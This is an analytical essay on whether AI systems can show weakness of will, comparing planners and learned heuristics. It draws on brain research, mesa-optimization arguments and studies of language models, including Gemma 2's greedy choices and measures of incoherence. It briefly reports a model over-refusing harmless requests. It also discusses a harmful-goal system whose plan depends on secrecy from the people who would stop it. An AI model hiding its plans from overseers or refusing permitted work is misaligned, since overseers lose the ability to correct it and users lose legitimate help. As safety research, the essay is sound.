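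Models often reason for longer than they need to. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five reasoning models wrote between 41 and 52 per cent of their reasoning after first reaching their final answer. Some of this may be useful checking, since there is no way to tell in advance that a check will confirm the answer. Boppana and colleagues tried stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as their probe predicted the answer with 95 per cent confidence. On the general-knowledge questions, this cut token use by 68 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy. This stopping rule resembles the one Keramati and colleagues proposed for animals.

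More effort means more written reasoning, but the reasoning does not necessarily have more influence on what the model does. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compares how models respond to harmful and harmless requests with thinking switched on and off. Between 70 and 97 per cent of decisions stayed the same, depending on the model and the set of requests. With thinking on, no model consistently improved at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. When they reasoned first, three of the models tended to comply too readily, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse too readily.

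## The argument from brains to AI and its weak points

A language model that reasons about a harmful request and then gives the answer it would have given without reasoning resembles a person whose resolutions don't affect what they do. Philosophers call acting against one's own judgment of what is best *weakness of will*, or *akrasia*. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander argues that AI systems may be prone to it for much the same reason people are.

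### Why an AI system might be weak-willed

Alexander's best guess about willpower is that a planning module in the mind makes long-term plans and competes with simpler instincts. The winner depends partly on fixed rules and partly on which of them has earned more reward in the past. He then imagines an AI system that learns by *gradient descent*, the usual training method, which improves a network's score through many small changes to its weights. His argument has five steps:

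1. The network first learns quick heuristics for its task.
2. Some of these later develop into a planner, which sits on top of the original heuristics.
3. The network now needs a policy for when to use the planner and when to use the heuristics.
4. This policy strongly favours the heuristics at first, because the new planner is worse at most things.
5. More training shifts control toward the planner, but may leave some situations in which the heuristics still prevail.

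Alexander expects weak-willed AI systems to arrive first and single-minded ones eventually. He says he doesn't know how true his account of human willpower is.

### How well the steps hold up

Gradient descent probably produces heuristics before planners. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it can reach a complicated algorithm only if performance improves more or less steadily along the way. A rule such as "jump when something flies at you" helps as soon as it exists, while a search procedure may need many parts in place before it helps at all.

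Princeton Insights' *The false duality of habitual versus goal-directed behavior* describes lever experiments in which rats show the opposite order, with goal-directed action first and habit later. But a rat can already plan when it first meets the lever, whereas a new network starts with random weights. Alexander's comparison is with evolution, which gave animals reflexes long before any of them could plan. The lever experiments are therefore weak evidence about which part forms first. They are more relevant to a network that already has a planner and then trains for a long time on one narrow task. Control in such a network might move back to the heuristics, as it did in Labiosa and Hanna's system, so more training does not always favour the planner.

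The word "instinct" also covers several things. Dayan (2021), in *When will's wont wants wanting*, discusses conflicts between temptations and long-term goals partly by distinguishing Pavlovian from instrumental control. Approaching food is Pavlovian, and pressing a lever because it has brought food is instrumental. A network has no inborn appetites, so its heuristics are more like learned habits than cravings. Instincts also don't always compete with plans. In one of Alexander's examples, hunger supplies the goal and planning leads him to the fridge.

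A planner may be built from heuristics rather than being a separate layer above them. In the Sokoban network, learned rules for starting and extending routes are part of the planner. *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, an essay on how planning might develop in a trained network, goes further and describes planning as a collection of heuristics for producing other heuristics. Conflicts could still occur in such a network, for instance between a finished route and a quick rule about pushing boxes, but they would not be between two separate modules.

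A system with a planner and heuristics needs a policy for choosing between them almost by definition, because something must determine which action it takes when the planner and a heuristic favour different ones. The policy need not be a separate component. In Hardwick's account of hurried responses, for example, people make whichever response is ready.

It is also reasonable to think that heuristics start with most of the control, but they can't have all of it. Gradient descent can improve a part of a network only if that part affects the output. If heuristics always overrode the planner, training could not improve it. A planner that develops during training must therefore already control the output in some situations, or at least change some close decisions. We should expect weakness of will to vary by situation, with the planner weakest where the heuristics already do well.

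### Signs of weak will in language models

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured something close to weakness of will in three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of fairly small language models from Google. In one task, a model had 50 presses to collect as much as it could from buttons with different average rewards, so it had to use some presses to try new buttons. The model wrote a short rationale before each press. The rationales were correct 87 per cent of the time, but even after a correct one, the model made the greedy choice in 64 per cent of cases, pressing the best button it had found so far.

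The smallest model had a different weakness. In tests where one button appeared repeatedly in the record of past presses, it chose that button 96 per cent of the time, whether or not pressing it had brought good rewards. The largest model chose the repeated button only 14 per cent of the time, though it was still greedy. The smallest model's behaviour resembles the habits without values that Miller and colleagues proposed, while greedy choice is closer to relying on a cached value.

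Further training with reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between rationale and action, as Alexander's argument would predict, although the models still explored too little. However, these are small models from 2024, and a correct rationale may not reflect how the network evaluated the buttons internally, since the experiments on early decisions showed that the written text and the decision can differ.

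Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. They gave models each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts. *Bias* is the error in the model's average answer, and *variance* is the scatter of its answers around that average. Their main measure is

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

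In question answering, coding and safety tests, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning were more incoherent but about as accurate. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a bad goal.

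Incoherence in this sense differs from weakness of will. Suppose a heuristic overrides the planner on a share p of attempts, always with the same wrong answer, and the planner is right the rest of the time. If we measure errors as squared distances, one of the versions Hägele and colleagues tried, incoherence is 1 − p. That gives 0.95 when the heuristic prevails on 5 per cent of attempts and 0 when it always prevails, the same as for a planner that always pursues the wrong goal. Random errors within a single process could also produce high incoherence. The results therefore fit Alexander's argument, but they don't show that heuristics are overriding planners, and the measure would miss the most consistent overrides.

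Acting against one's own assessment is not always a mistake. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) considers an agent that keeps conclusions its own self-assessment does not support. The conflict arises because the agent chooses which conclusions to keep using information that the self-assessment lacks. In the paper's example, discarding every conclusion the self-assessment does not support would remove the conflict but lose 57 well-founded conclusions. The paper recommends adding the missing information to the self-assessment instead. A developer who always let the planner override a heuristic could similarly lose information captured by the heuristic but missing from the planner's world model.

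### Why planning might take over

The opposing argument is that planners gain control as tasks become more varied. The formula from Hubinger and colleagues, which divides a training budget between search and ready-made tuning, shows how quickly the balance could change. As an illustration, suppose the budget is 10,000 units, and building a network that can apply x units of search uses x² of them. The best amount of search is then half the number of kinds of situation, for up to 200 kinds.

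| Kinds of situation | Search available in each | Ready-made tuning for each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 150 | 75 | 29 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 |

With 10 kinds of situation, heuristics do nearly all the work. With 200, they do none.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a preference for simple solutions favours search. A list of every turn in a long maze takes up more room than a general method for finding paths, so training might produce the method even if it uses only one maze. But rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a network that learns the game doesn't need to search. These considerations help to predict when a planner will form and how much it will contribute, but not whether it will prevail when a heuristic favours a different action.

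*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* describes how planning might come to prevail. In its example, a network learns to play platform games, at first through rules such as "jump over projectiles". Then the levels start to vary, and in some of them jumping also fires a weapon, or there are vases to protect and spiked ceilings to avoid. Eventually there are too many combinations to memorize, so a network that can work out a response to a new one has an advantage. Training therefore favours the beginnings of a world model, then a planner that uses it.

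At this stage the heuristics still outweigh the planner. But in search of more reward, the planner can lead the system into unfamiliar places, where the heuristics do badly. Training therefore gives the planner more weight, which lets it lead the system further from familiar places, until the planner dominates. The essay calls itself highly speculative and warns that its detailed story must be wrong.

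This feedback loop requires a planner with enough control to choose where the system goes, and training that continues once the system gets there. A program that explores games during training could meet both conditions. In a network whose weights no longer change, a planner could still lead the system somewhere new, but it would not gain influence by doing so. Heuristics can also stay in control in unfamiliar situations. KataGo's network gave confident but wrong evaluations of the rings of stones, and its search relied on them. The planner's world model may also be unreliable in new places. Variety during training is therefore a good reason to expect more planning, but a much weaker reason to expect planning to win every conflict.

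### Small parts that steer

A planner might not need to win many conflicts if a small component can direct a much larger system. Seth Herd, who has worked on computer models of the brain, defends a view of this kind in *Human preferences as RL critic values*. The component is the *critic*, which estimates how much reward a situation will lead to. Human behaviour might depend mainly on this critic, which is simpler than the representations and habits in the rest of the brain. If developers built AI in a similar way, they could inspect the critic, or edit it to change the system's goals, without understanding the whole network.

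A critic can steer behavior by training habits, since its estimates affect which actions the system learns to repeat. It can also guide a search by scoring imagined outcomes, as AlphaZero's network does. Herd also describes systems that form an explicit goal and break it into smaller ones. A simple way to build one is to prompt a language model to write a plan for a stated goal and then work through the steps.

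The view is plausible up to a point, since a thermostat controls a heating system much larger than itself. But a critic's estimates are learned values, so the planner may be serving a heuristic that steers the system, like the habit that sends Ana to the casino. Herd's view supports the claim that a small part can steer an AI system, but that part need not be a planner. And when the goal is only a sentence in a prompt, the rest of the network has to act on it. The Gemma 2 models often failed to act on their own rationales.

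### One learner instead of two

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, rejects the standard picture of two decision systems that Drummond and Niv present. He regards the whole brain as one model-based learner, with the cortex supplying the model. Part of the disagreement is about the term "model-based", which he applies to any learner whose choices depend on both a world model and reward, even if it doesn't search through futures one step at a time.

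Byrnes's account of weakness of will differs in substance too. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, last revised in July 2026, he considers someone who wants to get up but is enjoying a soft pillow. He describes a contest between two thoughts, "me getting out of bed" and "this pillow feels good", whereas Alexander's account would make this a contest between a plan and an instinct. The same system gives both thoughts a value, which Byrnes calls *valence*. Thoughts with positive valence last longer and prompt the person to think of ways to make them come true.

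The person can therefore plan for either side. They might promise themselves a coffee at the station if they get up now, or look for reasons why five more minutes in bed would be fine. The two sides are not quite equal, because elaborate plans usually make people think about themselves. Someone who has decided to quit smoking might start to work out how to get a cigarette, notice what they are doing, and dislike the thought of themselves smoking, which can end the planning early. Long and careful planning therefore tends to serve goals that people are happy to see themselves pursue.

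On this account, willpower means deliberately holding one thought in mind so that others can't displace it. Byrnes hypothesizes that willpower often fails because people have an innate dislike of doing this. As far as he knows, nobody has tested this hypothesis in the brain.

If Byrnes is right, Alexander's second step fails, because there is no planner for instincts to override. An AI system built similarly could still be inconsistent, but the conflict would be between goals that it pursues through planning. Its lapses might therefore be skilful, and we could not assume that it would do what it had carefully planned.

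The lesion experiments count against the strongest form of this view. Damage to different parts of the striatum removed different kinds of control, which is hard to explain with a single learner unless its parts can do quite different jobs. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues suggest an intermediate position. They note that habits and goal-directed actions depend on clearly separable circuits, but that model-based and model-free representations largely overlap. Planning and cached values might therefore belong to one system that evaluates actions, while habits are simple links between situations and responses outside that system. Byrnes would then be mostly right about planning and cached values, but Alexander's contest could still occur between a plan and a reflex.

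### What an occasional override costs

Suppose an AI system does have a planner, and heuristics override it at random on 5 per cent of steps. The chance that a 20-step plan runs without a single override is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36 per cent. If any slip ruins the plan, the planner fails nearly two times in three.

A planner that can replan does much better than one that can't. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski distinguishes selection, which compares many candidates before producing one, from control, which follows a single path and corrects it along the way. His main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. A chess program combines the two, since it searches before every move in a game it can play only once.

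Suppose heuristics override the planner on 5 per cent of steps, and each override sets the system back by one step, from which the planner continues. The system then makes 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 steps of progress per step taken on average, so it reaches a goal 20 steps away in about 22 steps. If heuristics overrode the planner on 40 per cent of steps, the system would still reach the goal, in 100 steps on average.

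| Overrides on 5 per cent of steps | Result for a 20-step plan |
|---|---|
| At random, and any slip ruins the plan | Succeeds 36% of the time |
| At random, and the planner can undo every slip | Succeeds, in about 22 steps on average |
| At random, and one slip in ten is beyond repair | Succeeds about 90% of the time |
| Always at the same unavoidable step | Never succeeds |

In the last row, the heuristic overrides the planner at only one step in 20, but the planner keeps returning to that step and being overridden again. If its world model included the heuristic, the planner could plan around it. The driver, for example, could ask a passenger for a reminder before the junction, much as the person in bed uses the promise of a coffee.

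The override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how safe or dependable a system is. Occasional lapses would offer little protection against a system with a harmful goal if it could recover from them. They would offer more if its plan depended on secrecy, because one visible lapse could alert the people who would stop it. In a system with a good goal, a single irreversible lapse may matter more than a hundred reversible ones.

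Heuristics can also control a system without overriding the planner, by determining when the planner runs. Suppose a learned rule calls the planner at 50 of a system's 1,000 steps. At the other 950 steps, the planner doesn't rank any actions, so no action goes against its ranking. A researcher who counted overrides might find none, even if the planner had chosen only 5 per cent of the actions.

But if each of the 50 calls to the planner produced a 20-step plan, and the heuristics followed it faithfully, the planner would have shaped all 1,000 steps. To tell whether the planner or the heuristics control the system's behavior, we would need to know how many steps each plan covers and what triggers each call.

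### Where networks differ from brains

Even a correct theory of arbitration in brains might not apply to AI systems, which learn and compute differently. Some of these differences weaken the argument from brains to AI, but others support it.

Gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network to reduce a single measure of error, called the *loss*. Brains seem to use several teaching signals, such as surprising rewards in one part of the striatum and surprising movements in another. If a heuristic in a network often overrides the planner with bad results, training can weaken the heuristic, improve it, or give the planner more influence. This makes harmful overrides less likely in situations like those in training, but offers little protection in new ones. Training doesn't particularly favour the planner either, because the heuristic may improve until planning adds nothing. Developers usually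 train a language model first to predict text and later to earn reward, so some heuristics may remain from the earlier stage, which used a different loss. Schmied and colleagues suspect that their smallest model's habit of copying frequent actions came from its early training.

Evolution selects genes, which shape the brain's connections only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this favours compact, general methods such as search. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so a large network has room for many separate rules. Heuristics are therefore more likely to dominate in AI than the comparison with brains would suggest.

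Planning also burdens the brain, as Kool and colleagues point out, though energy is probably a minor part of the burden. Byrnes notes that the whole brain runs on about 20 watts and that hard thinking changes this by a small fraction at most, whereas running can take 800 watts. He thinks the main drawback of concentrating on one thing is that the brain can't think about anything else. A planner that runs inside a network's ordinary computation has no such drawback at the moment of action, because the network does the same amount of work whether or not the plan affects the output. So one of the main reasons brains fall back on habit doesn't apply, which favours the planner. Written reasoning does take extra time and money, and if developers penalize long reasoning, they recreate the pressure toward quick responses.

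The fixed amount of computation also has a drawback. A language model passes its input through the same number of layers for each token, so it can't extend a pass to finish a long search. This favours heuristics when the model has to answer at once. A network can get around the limit by carrying its memory forward, as the Sokoban network does, or by writing out intermediate results. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect networks that can store and recall information to be more likely to develop search. But a heuristic can intervene at every additional written step. Whether longer reasoning helps the planner depends on whether the model can detect and correct its errors, as in the arithmetic of the 20-step plan.

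Finally, a planner in a network may share its weights with the heuristics. Researchers can disable one system in a rat's brain and spare the other, but a trained network may have no boundary that makes this possible. Shared weights make conflict less likely, because the planner and the heuristics rely on the same features and tend to make the same mistakes. They also make it harder to correct either one separately, since training that weakens a bad heuristic could damage the planner. The planner may rank a bad action highest for the same reason that the heuristic triggers it. Neither then overrides the other, which weakens the comparison with brains without favouring either side.
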